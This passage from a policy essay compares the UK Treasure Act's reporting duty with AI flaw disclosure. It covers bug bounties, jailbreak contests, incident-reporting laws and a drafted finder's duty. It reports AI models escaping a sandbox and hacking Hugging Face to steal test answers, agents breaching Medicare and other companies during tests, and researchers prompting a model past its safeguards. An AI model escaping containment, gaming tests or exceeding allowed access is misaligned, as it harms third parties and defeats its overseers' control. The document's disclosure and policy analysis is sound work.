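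The Act's own maximum sentence of three months adds little in a case like this, as the long sentences show. The prospect of a reward was also weak. The half that finders usually receive would have been well over £1 million for this hoard, but the minister could have reduced or refused it because these men had no right to be searching there. Finders who have already broken a rule have less to gain from coming forward, and the same would be true of the two researchers who broke the AI companies' terms of use.

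Such a large and valuable hoard was also unusually hard to hide, because it involved several people and dozens of coins that experts would recognise. A detectorist who pockets one silver brooch and never sells it may leave no evidence.

### Scotland's wider duty

Scottish law in effect requires finders to report every object of archaeological significance, whatever it is made of. Under this common-law system, still called treasure trove, they don't have to work out whether a brooch contains enough silver or offers exceptional historical insight. The Crown can claim the find and allocate it to a museum. The reward normally goes to the finder, and the landowner has no right to a share.

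Scotland's treasure trove system recorded over 6,000 reported finds in 2024/25, according to *Scotland’s First Treasure Trove Annual Event Marks Launch of New Report* (2025), published by the King's and Lord Treasurer's Remembrancer (KLTR), who represents the Crown in matters of ownerless property. *Rare £15,000 royal coin among Scotland’s top archaeological discoveries*, in Scottish Legal News, reported that more than 1,300 finds were going to museums.

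The Scottish total is about 1,100 finds per million people. The Portable Antiquities Scheme, which relies mainly on voluntary reports, recorded about 1,300 per million in England and Wales in 2024. The comparison is rough because much of Scotland is poorly suited to metal detecting and the two systems may count finds differently. Still, these figures show no sign that a duty to report everything produces far more reports than a narrow duty combined with voluntary reporting to a friendly archaeologist.

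Stuart Campbell, who ran the Scottish system at National Museums Scotland, thought such a broad duty was workable partly because Scotland had so few detectorists. Bland cites his figure of no more than 500 in 2013. Since then, finds have increased beyond what the procedures can handle. According to KLTR's *Publication of Treasure Trove Review report*, an official review in 2024 endorsed the system's basic principles but called for more investment in staff and technology and faster handling of reports. In March 2026 KLTR revised the code of practice for the first time since 2014, partly to reduce the backlog.

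### Delays and overstretched staff

England and Wales have a similar problem. Of the finds reported in 2023, 13% still had no outcome in November 2025, at least 22 months later. Tess Machling, an archaeologist, told the Museums Association in 2026 that the system was "strained to breaking". She said that determining a find's status can take years, and that liaison officers can feel underpaid, short of resources and often bullied. Detectorists complain about the wait and the size of rewards. Machling also objects to the time museum staff spend raising money to pay those rewards.

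These are one critic's observations, though she says many colleagues share them. Bland also described delays more than a decade earlier, writing that many coroners gave treasure low priority and that waits of a year or more for an inquest were common. He called the Portable Antiquities Scheme's success perhaps its biggest problem, because it would never have enough staff to record everything. From 2010 the scheme let some amateurs record their own finds under supervision, but by 2015 only 167 people had done so.

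Angie Bolton, a curator in Oxfordshire who worked for the scheme for 22 years, defends it. She told the Museums Association that liaison officers have been a good influence on detectorists, citing the number of recorded finds, and that officers try to reach newcomers before they pick up bad habits. That work takes time, and the same officers must also handle a growing number of finds.

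## What happens now when an outsider finds a dangerous flaw?

An outsider who finds a flaw in an AI model normally reports it to the company that built the model. There is no equivalent of the coroner, whom finders must notify under the Treasure Act. The company's own rules determine most of what happens next, and those rules grew out of coordinated disclosure in software security.

### The ordinary route

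Suppose someone finds a hole in a web browser that would let an attacker read other people's email. They check what the browser maker's disclosure policy covers, then send the company instructions for reproducing the problem. The company confirms the hole, judges how serious it is and starts on a fix. Meanwhile the finder keeps quiet for an agreed period, often 90 days. Once users have the fix, the company or the finder publishes the details so that other programmers can avoid the same mistake. The finder gets the credit and, if the company runs a bug bounty, some money.

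If the company does nothing, the finder can publish when the time runs out. This pressure seems to work. Longpre and colleagues cite evidence that disclosure has led companies to fix flaws much faster.

AI companies follow the same procedure when they find flaws themselves. Anthropic (2026) uses its model Claude to look for vulnerabilities in open-source software, and outside security firms help check the results and warn the software's maintainers. Anthropic gives them time to fix the problem before it publishes the details.

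This procedure works badly for a universal jailbreak. Finders usually put pressure on a slow company by threatening to publish, but a responsible finder could hardly publish a way to get help with pathogens.

### Three companies' rules

The two researchers in the invented case have a jailbreak that works on three American companies' models. If those companies were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, none of their public bug bounties would normally pay for it.

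Anthropic's bounty programme on the platform HackerOne covers vulnerabilities in the company's infrastructure and code. The rules published on 7 May 2026 exclude jailbreaks and harmful answers. Anthropic asks anyone who finds one to email a separate address with enough detail to reproduce it. For reports within the programme, Anthropic promises to reply within three business days and to investigate promptly, but sets no deadline for a fix. It pays only the first person to report a given vulnerability. Finders may not demand payment as a condition of telling the company what they know, so they have to report the discovery before they know whether they will be paid, much as finders of treasure do.

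The same rules forbid finders to tell anyone else about a vulnerability, or even that it exists, until Anthropic gives written permission. They may still report similar vulnerabilities to other companies. The policy that Anthropic replaced that day asked finders to send a separate report to every affected company, and Anthropic did not offer to forward reports. It is unclear whether any of these terms apply to a jailbreak emailed to the other address.

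OpenAI added a public Safety Bug Bounty to its security bounty in March 2026. Much of it concerns agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as browsing the web on a user's behalf. An attacker might, for example, plant text that hijacks somebody's agent and makes it leak private information. OpenAI accepts a report of this kind only if the attack works at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). A threshold makes sense because models behave differently from one attempt to the next, but half would be far too high for reports that a model helps with a biological weapon.

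OpenAI's programme also excludes jailbreaks. The company may make case-by-case exceptions for flaws that lead directly to harm and have a clear remedy. According to SecurityWeek, the programme runs on the platform Bugcrowd under the same rules as the security bounty, with some additions. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the top reward as $7,500.

Google's AI bounty has a higher top reward. SecurityWeek reports that it offers up to $20,000, before bonuses, for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship Google product. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* puts the maximum at $30,000 and says Google had awarded over $430,000 in about two years for flaws in AI products.

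Google has excluded jailbreaks because preventing them completely may be impossible and because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, according to its policy as quoted in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025). The second reason is a good one in ordinary security, where the victim is usually another user whose data the attacker wants. It makes little sense for a jailbreak that helps with pathogens, because the danger comes from the user and the victims may never have used the model.

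| Programme | Who can take part | Does a jailbreak count? | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public bug bounty | Anyone who meets its conditions | No | No maximum in the rules |
| Anthropic's programme for Claude Fable 5 | Security researchers | Yes, if it concerns cyberattacks | No figure in the announcement |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Researchers who apply | No, with rare exceptions | $7,500 |
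| OpenAI's Bio Bounty | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts | Yes, if it is universal and concerns biology | $50,000 |
| Google's AI bounty | Outside researchers | No | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |

### Prizes for breaking biological safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI pay for universal jailbreaks in special programmes. These work more like competitions than like the Treasure Act, because the company chooses the model, the questions and usually the participants.

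In August 2024 Anthropic offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in areas such as chemical and biological weapons. It also tested a prototype filter by giving participants ten forbidden questions and two months to get Claude to answer them all in detail. Anthropic estimates that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and VentureBeat reports that none succeeded.

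A later version did not hold up as well. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack it for a week, with eight levels to pass and $20,000 for the first person to pass them all with a single jailbreak. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams shared $55,000, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Later that year Anthropic held another private round, offering up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of a system it had not yet released.

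The February result is a good argument for letting outsiders try to break the filter. It also shows that a company can take little reassurance from a test in which nobody succeeds, although the two versions of the filter differed, so the results are not strictly comparable.

OpenAI has run similar contests for biology. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that would get the model to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry without setting off its moderation system. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same amount for five questions. In July 2026 OpenAI made the programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The announcement did not mention whether anyone had won the earlier prizes (OpenAI, 2026).

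Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement for GPT-5.5 covered participants' prompts, findings and communications with the company. There are obvious reasons for this secrecy, but if the two researchers joined the programme to claim the $50,000, they might no longer be free to warn Anthropic and Google that the same jailbreak worked on their models. They would have to read the agreement carefully, or warn the other companies before signing.

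An outsider who enters a jailbreak in OpenAI's contest might still not win. The jailbreak would have to work on OpenAI's chosen questions, and it might fail on those while producing alarming answers to others. These contests also offer no prize for showing that a model has a dangerous capability its developer has not reported. Participants have to get past the safeguards, and someone who could also show that the answers would help start an outbreak would earn nothing extra.

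### When a government steps in

One recent case began without a bounty, after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt the model past its safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. In one instance it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it cut off access for everyone.

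Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company's engineers then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and that the model returned on 1 July. The episode took about three weeks, which is quick for a fix but a very long time for customers to go without the product. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests from programmers, a drawback that remained after the model returned.

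Anthropic argues that the discovery was never very dangerous because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. The company had good reason to play the matter down, but it named the models it tested, so others can check. Its account omits how the report reached the government. It is also a weak guide to how officials would treat two unknown researchers, because Amazon was already one of Anthropic's cybersecurity partners.

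Since then Anthropic has opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks, and has drafted a scale for grading jailbreaks by severity. It has also promised to notify government officials of significant jailbreaks and to have staff watch the main reporting channels around the clock. These commitments are voluntary, and they would not help the two researchers get a biological jailbreak into the new programme.

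### What other AI companies do

Most AI companies have thought about this much less. Piao and his colleagues at the University of Edinburgh took 264 companies from lists of AI products by the market research firm Gartner. They searched the companies' websites, the main bounty platforms and the standard files in which websites publish security contacts. They found 168 policies or contact pages, 48 of which mentioned flaws in AI.

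The researchers divided the relevant parts of those 48 policies into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two of them sorted the same 100 passages independently and mostly agreed, and one then did the rest. They also went through archived versions to see how the policies had changed up to August 2025. In the latest version of the paper, Piao and colleagues put the companies into three classes:

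| Class | Companies | Share | What the class means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | 17% | The company explains which AI flaws it accepts, or offers another channel for them |
| Silent | 115 | 44% | The company takes reports about security but does not mention AI |
| Restrictive | 103 | 39% | The company has no reporting channel, or refuses reports about AI |

"Restrictive" makes the companies in the last class sound more hostile than they are. Only seven of the 103 expressly refuse reports about AI. The researchers found no reporting channel at the other 96, many of which may be young firms that haven't set one up. The sample also includes many companies that don't train frontier models. Among the companies that provide models, only 8% had no way to report a flaw, and about half mentioned AI in their policies.

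When companies do mention AI, they tend to accept reports of the flaws that look most like ordinary security holes. They put unauthorised access to data in scope all nine times they mentioned it, but jailbreaks only three times out of 11. They split almost evenly on harmful or insecure output, with ten mentions in favour of including it and 12 against.

Bounty payments follow a similar pattern. The study found 33 bounties with public prices for AI flaws, and 20 of them used the same scale as for other vulnerabilities. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most others of similar severity, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for the worst conventional one.

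Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents from a public database. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only about 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. The database relies heavily on news stories, which probably exaggerates the gap, because journalists are more likely to cover a chatbot that insults someone than a data leak that was quietly repaired.

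The study listed OpenAI among eight companies that took reports of AI flaws through a separate channel and paid nothing for them. That is now out of date for OpenAI, whose 2026 bounty pays for some of those flaws, though still not for ordinary jailbreaks.

### One report for everyone

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors from AI, security, law and policy, makes three proposals for improving how flaws are reported. Researchers would use a standard report and follow agreed rules for testing models, so that a company could reproduce a flaw and judge it quickly. Developers would accept reports about a much wider range of flaws than security holes, and would offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to punish research done in good faith. A coordination centre would pass reports of transferable flaws to every company that might be affected.

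The coordination centre would help the two researchers most. They could report once and leave someone else to work out which other models have the same weakness, a job that two people with ordinary accounts cannot do thoroughly. The standard report would save them time. Without the safe harbour, they might not dare to report at all.

Longpre and a partly different group next built FLARE-AI, which puts some of this into practice. They began by comparing 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security organisations and incident databases, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and many of the AI researchers consulted did not know which systems existed. Two forms asked whether the finder had already made the flaw public, although the people who receive reports said they needed to know this to decide what was urgent.

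Between June and August 2025 the group also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Finders wanted a short form, while the companies wanted enough detail to act on. FLARE-AI is designed to satisfy both. It opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are compulsory, but finders can fill in up to 30.

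The system then produces a report that other organisations' software can read. The finder can just download it, or send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. FLARE-AI does not keep a copy by default. It won't accept reports about child sexual abuse material, since possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime, and instead directs people to the proper authorities.

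This would have spared the two researchers most of the work of writing to three companies. It might also have led them into a serious mistake, because when a finder names a model, the system suggests recipients that can include incident databases as well as the developer. Some of those databases exist to inform the public, which makes them suitable for a report about a biased hiring tool but not for a working biological jailbreak. Longpre and colleagues recognise that, without proper controls on access, someone could abuse the distribution system, but they leave the choice of recipients to the finder.

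In modest testing so far, security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found. They pointed out confusing terms and missing options, and the group fixed them. Nobody has measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. It also cannot make a company answer, pay or forgive a breach of the company's terms.

### Could reporting a flaw get the finder into trouble?

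The researchers broke each company's terms of use, so the most likely penalty is losing their accounts. A company could also sue for breach of contract, although suing two people who had come forward to help would be bad publicity. Losing access may matter more than a lawsuit, because researchers need to use the model to check whether the fix works and to look for the next flaw.

Criminal law is less clear. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to knowingly gain unauthorised access to a program or data. Parliament passed it without a specific defence for security research. The researchers used their own accounts and only typed questions, so a prosecution looks unlikely, but a prosecutor could argue that the companies never authorised them to get past the safeguards.

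All three companies are American, and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows private lawsuits as well as prosecutions. The Supreme Court narrowed that law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a case about a police officer who took money to search a database he was entitled to use. The Court held that his improper purpose did not make the search a crime under the Act. Jailbreakers can argue that they also used a system that was open to them. But the Court did not decide whether a contract can put part of a system off limits, and a company might argue that its safeguards do so regardless. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue.

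The researchers' folder of transcripts could also expose them to prosecution under section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000. The section makes it an offence to possess a record of information likely to be useful to someone preparing an act of terrorism, unless the holder has a reasonable excuse. Keeping the transcripts to warn the developers seems like a strong excuse, but it would be less convincing if the researchers had kept them for a year and told no one.

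Safe harbours are meant to remove some of these worries, but they are patchy. Piao and colleagues found them in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and only 18% of those that didn't. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who make a good-faith effort to follow its rules, but it decides who has done so, and it does not promise to leave their accounts open. Because its bounty excludes jailbreaks, the researchers could not be sure that the promise covered them.

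HackerOne offers companies standard safe-harbour clauses, including a general one and one for AI research. In its record of Anthropic's rules from May 2026, the entries for both are blank. Anthropic's older disclosure programme, which stopped taking new reports the same day, had adopted the general clause.

Even a generous safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. The researchers tested three companies' models, so they would need a safe harbour from each, and none of these would stop a prosecutor who considered the testing a crime.

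## Could finders be put under a legal duty to report?

No AI law in the United States or the European Union requires an outsider to report a dangerous discovery. Several laws require developers to report, but mostly after somebody has been hurt. The UK Parliament could create a duty for finders, using section 8 of the Treasure Act as a starting point. The new law would need a much shorter deadline than the Act's 14 days, and it would have to protect finders from prosecution for the research itself.

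### The duties that exist

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this causes death or injury;
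- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It lists help with a biological weapon as one possible cause.

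New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition of an incident but give developers less time to report. The reporting rules are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Neither law is in force yet. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, and most of the Illinois law takes effect on the same day, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

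The EU's AI Act covers developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice suggests deadlines for them. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices of all kinds.

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 2026 |
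| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from reasonable belief | State emergency agency and Attorney General | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Duty since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
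| EU code of practice | Developers that have signed it | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | As under the AI Act | Voluntary |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of digital products | A vulnerability that someone is exploiting, or a severe security incident | First warning in 24 hours, more detail in 72 | National cybersecurity response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Reporting duty since September 2026 |

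All three state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In that case it can tell the police or another suitable authority.

Nothing in the table requires an outside finder to report. Even China's rules on software vulnerabilities, which make manufacturers report to the government, only encourage outsiders to report.

The Cyber Resilience Act lets anyone report a vulnerability voluntarily, and the three states must give the public a way to report critical safety incidents. California uses a secure online portal, according to *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a page about the law from the state's emergency office, Cal OES.

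The two researchers in the invented case could use the portal, but their discovery is not a critical safety incident. Nobody has stolen a model's weights or come to harm, and the developers have not lost control of anything. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer, but here the researchers got around the model's safeguards. The office must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review reports from the public.

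Telling the developer might have more effect. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. In the invented case, the developer that had published reassuring test results could find it harder to rely on that exception if it repeated those results after reading the researchers' transcripts.

The state laws may not survive in their present form. A draft under negotiation in the US Senate would override them, according to a September report (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). No broad federal duty exists to replace them (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). In October a White House task force announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents, and it put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process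 (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Companies that want to stay on good terms with the government may treat the announcement as law, although it is not a statute.

One federal bill comes closer to what a treasure law covers. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes the bill, introduced in June, which would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities. This duty could apply before anyone was hurt, but it would still fall on the developer, which may not know what an outsider has found.

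### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes an incident that occurred while OpenAI was testing how well two models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment with no internet access. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to get out, then hacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

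Arnold and Llerena, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, asked whether the state laws would require OpenAI to report this. Three of the four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm of a kind that had not occurred. Only the category for deceptive models was left, and it has three elements, all of which the incident would have to meet:

- **Deception of the developer.** The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every means available, and the public evidence did not show whether they had tried to hide it.
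- **No test designed to provoke the behaviour.** This element is arguably met. OpenAI had designed a test of hacking in a controlled environment, and as far as anyone knows it did not plan for an attack on a real company.
- **A materially higher catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest to show. Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, which is a long way from 50 deaths or $1 billion.

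They concluded that the laws arguably did not cover the breach. According to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials later said that the breach fell below the state's threshold. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that no AI breakout had clearly met that threshold by the end of November.

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, though it may not have had to. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights and serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's guidance adds cybersecurity breaches but is not binding. Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and began to investigate. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission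 planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

Under the American definition, a company must know too much about an incident before it has any duty to report it, such as whether a model was deceptive or whether an escape has made a catastrophe more likely. Officials would want a report to help them find out these things. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of information that is unexpected, that indicates advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that shows a failure of safety or security. GovAI would extend the duty to near misses. Arnold and Llerena's wording would suit a finder's duty better than anything in the state laws, because it would easily cover the researchers' universal jailbreak.

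Hugging Face was an outsider that had discovered what someone else's models could do. It announced the breach five days before OpenAI named the models, so a law requiring finders to report would have to allow reports from people who can't say which model they encountered. GovAI recommends more reliable ways of tracing an agent to whoever is responsible for it, which would also help in such cases.

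### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It accessed public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*), but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. The company told Services Australia, the government agency responsible, on 10 September (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*), 12 weeks after the breach. The prime minister called this "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

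OpenAI did not know about the breach for most of that time. Fischer and Presta say the company waited a month after discovering it before emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI has since apologised, saying it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to complete its own investigation. The government may have caused some of the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and texts that reveal delays in Canberra.

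A 15-day deadline like California's would have cut the month of waiting in half. It would not have shortened the roughly two months before OpenAI noticed the breach, because a deadline can only start once somebody knows about the breach. The general inbox is easier to fix, since a law can specify who receives the report.

In another case, Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it. Google said nothing publicly until the *Wall Street Journal* asked, nearly two months later. The lab would count as a finder under a treasure law if it had noticed what the model was doing, but none of the laws in the table would have required the lab to tell anyone.

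### Drafting a finder's duty

A UK duty could begin with a clause on who must report and what they must know. In the draft below, "the office" means whichever body receives the reports.

> (1) A person who tests a frontier model must notify the office if they discover a dangerous capability or a vulnerability and believe, or have reasonable grounds for believing, that it could help someone cause grave harm. Any other person who makes such a discovery must notify the office if they actually believe this.

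Section 8 of the Treasure Act applies the "reasonable grounds" standard to everyone. That is tolerable because most finders are detectorists, who chose a hobby with rules they can learn. Many users of general-purpose AI have never thought about biological weapons and could not tell a dangerous answer from a wrong one. It would be unfair to prosecute a teenager for not realising that something a chatbot wrote was significant.

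The draft therefore holds people to the stricter standard only if they were testing the model, by trying to get past its safeguards or to measure what it could do. A microbiologist who comes across a dangerous capability during ordinary work would have to report it only if she understood what she had seen.

Testers may not be able to judge danger either. Neither of the two researchers is a biologist. The office could publish a list of subjects and state that a tester has reasonable grounds if a model repeatedly gives detailed answers on a listed subject that it would normally refuse to give. The researchers could then tell that they had to report even if they didn't know whether the answers were correct. This would produce false alarms, but experts at the office are better able to screen them out than two amateurs.

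SB 53 excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. The office might want a similar exclusion, but the finder should not have to apply it, because that would mean searching for weapons information.

The words "frontier model" also leave a gap. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that spreads by itself between devices. Matias and Zhang (2026) cite this in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* to argue for independent incident reporting that also covers open models and agents. Parliament could widen the duty, but developers can't fix models on machines they don't control, so the office would have fewer people to tell who could help.

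### Is 14 days too long?

> (2) The person must send a first notice within 72 hours of first having that belief or those grounds, and a full report within 14 days. If they learn that someone else is using or spreading the discovery, they must send the first notice within 24 hours.

A jailbreak can spread in hours, so the first notice has to come much sooner than the Treasure Act requires.

The reporting deadline is only part of the delay, however, because the developer also needs time to make a fix. Anthropic needed about three weeks to train a new filter for Claude Fable 5 and bring the model back. Suppose a developer took as long to fix the researchers' jailbreak but left its model running. Reporting on the third day instead of the fourteenth would cut the public's exposure from about five weeks to between three and four. That reduction is well worth having, but most of the exposure would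 remain.

Very short deadlines would be hard on finders, who need time to show that an alarming answer is part of a pattern and may also have jobs. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours to companies with lawyers and staff on call, and it would be harsh to give hobbyists less. Both states count the 72 hours from when the developer has facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief", which is very close to the Treasure Act's test.

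Splitting the report in two would make the 72-hour deadline manageable. Arnold and Llerena suggest the same for developers when writing a full report at once would hamper their efforts to contain an incident. The first notice would name the models, the kind of harm and a way to contact the finder. It would leave out the jailbreak, so the finder could safely send it by ordinary email. The office would then arrange a secure way to hand over the rest.

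The researchers found their jailbreak on a Monday, so they would have until Thursday to send the first notice. On Friday they learned that it also worked on two other companies' models, and they could add that finding to the full report.

No deadline helps once someone has posted a jailbreak in public, so the law also has to deal with copies.

> (3) A person who has a working copy of the discovery must not give it to anyone except the office, an affected developer or a professional adviser. This restriction ends 90 days after the full report unless a court extends it. A person who receives a copy must report it as if they had made the discovery, unless someone has already reported it.

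The last sentence borrows from section 8A of the Treasure Act, the dormant provision on people who acquire unreported treasure. Under that section, a later holder commits no offence if someone else has already notified the coroner or an investigation has taken place. The section applies to anyone who "acquires property" in an object. It requires courts to ignore the Crown's ownership for this purpose, because otherwise a dealer could argue that he had never acquired property in the object. Possession of a working copy is a simpler test for a piece of text.

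### Recipients, excuses and penalties

> (4) A person may send the notice to an affected developer or an approved intermediary instead. The recipient must forward it to the office within 24 hours.

Many finders will want to tell the company first, as finders of treasure go to a Finds Liaison Officer instead of the coroner. A developer has more reason than an archaeologist to delay passing on bad news, so the draft gives it a deadline. The office would also need its own staffed address. OpenAI apparently either could not find such an address in Australia or did not look for one.

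> (5) A person has a defence if they had a reasonable excuse for not reporting and continued to have it. A contract cannot prevent anyone from reporting to the office.

A finder would be excused if they sent the notice to a developer that then failed to forward it. Having agreed to keep quiet should not excuse a finder from reporting. It would be absurd if the non-disclosure agreements in OpenAI's biology contests stopped the people best at finding universal jailbreaks from reporting them. Illinois will forbid developers to make contracts that stop employees from reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities, but only for employees whose job is to deal with critical safety incidents. The draft would extend this protection to outsiders.

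> (6) A person who reports late may have to pay a civil penalty and may lose any reward. A person who deliberately conceals a discovery, or sells it to someone other than an affected developer, commits an offence.

Copying the Treasure Act's three-month prison term would treat finders more harshly than Illinois will treat developers. A large frontier developer that fails to report a critical safety incident there will face a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation, but no prison term. A hobbyist should not face a harsher kind of punishment than the company whose model is dangerous. Prison makes more sense for somebody who sells a biological jailbreak to the highest bidder.

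Prosecutors would also need time, because such a sale might stay hidden for months. The 2009 amendments to the Treasure Act sensibly allow a prosecution to begin up to six months after the prosecutor has enough evidence, but no more than three years after the offence.

### Where the duty applies

> (7) This duty applies to anyone who is in the United Kingdom when they make the discovery or receive a copy, wherever the developer is based.

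A hoard lies in one coroner's district, but the researchers' jailbreak involved two people in England, three American companies and computers that could be anywhere. A British court can easily deal with only one part of this, the finder's location, which the finder also knows.

This leaves out most of the world's finders. A researcher in Berlin who found the same jailbreak would have no duty to tell the British office, though she could choose to. A British finder could also evade the duty by claiming to have made the discovery abroad. Section 8A deals with a similar excuse by presuming, in a coroner's investigation, that an object came from England and Wales unless there is evidence otherwise. The office could make the same presumption when it looks into a report, but a criminal court should still require proof.

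### When an AI agent is the finder

Suppose the researchers set an AI agent to test models overnight. It finds a universal jailbreak, writes it to a file and moves on to the next task, but nobody reads the file for a week.

> (8) If an AI agent makes the discovery, the finder is the person who gave the agent its task. The reporting period starts when that person learns of the discovery, or would have learned of it by checking the agent's work with reasonable care.

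The agent can't be the finder, because it is not a legal person and a court cannot fine it. Without a clause like this, there might be no finder. Fischer and Presta describe a comparable gap in the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which requires proof that an attacker acted intentionally, so it is unclear who is responsible when an agent hacks something by itself.

The duty could also fall on the company that built the agent or the one that hosts it, but both may have thousands of customers and no reason to read the file. The person who set the task chose what the agent would look for and will see the results.

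"Reasonable care" would depend on the task. People who send an agent to hunt for jailbreaks should not wait a week to read what it finds. Someone whose agent got past another model's safeguards while booking a train would have little reason to search its records. The rule would have to apply to a large number of agents. According to Matias and Zhang, people had deployed hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments.

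### Would the duty make finders incriminate themselves?

To comply with a duty to report, the researchers would have to explain how they broke three companies' terms of use, and perhaps the Computer Misuse Act or terrorism law as well. They would therefore face a penalty for withholding information that might be used as evidence against them.

European human rights law allows some compulsion of this kind. In *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that the trial of Guinness's former chief executive was unfair because prosecutors had used answers that inspectors forced him to give about a takeover. But in *O'Halloran and Francis v United Kingdom* (2007), the court let Britain require car owners to say who was driving when a speed camera caught their car. The court reasoned that the question was narrow and that drivers accept that they are subject to rules.

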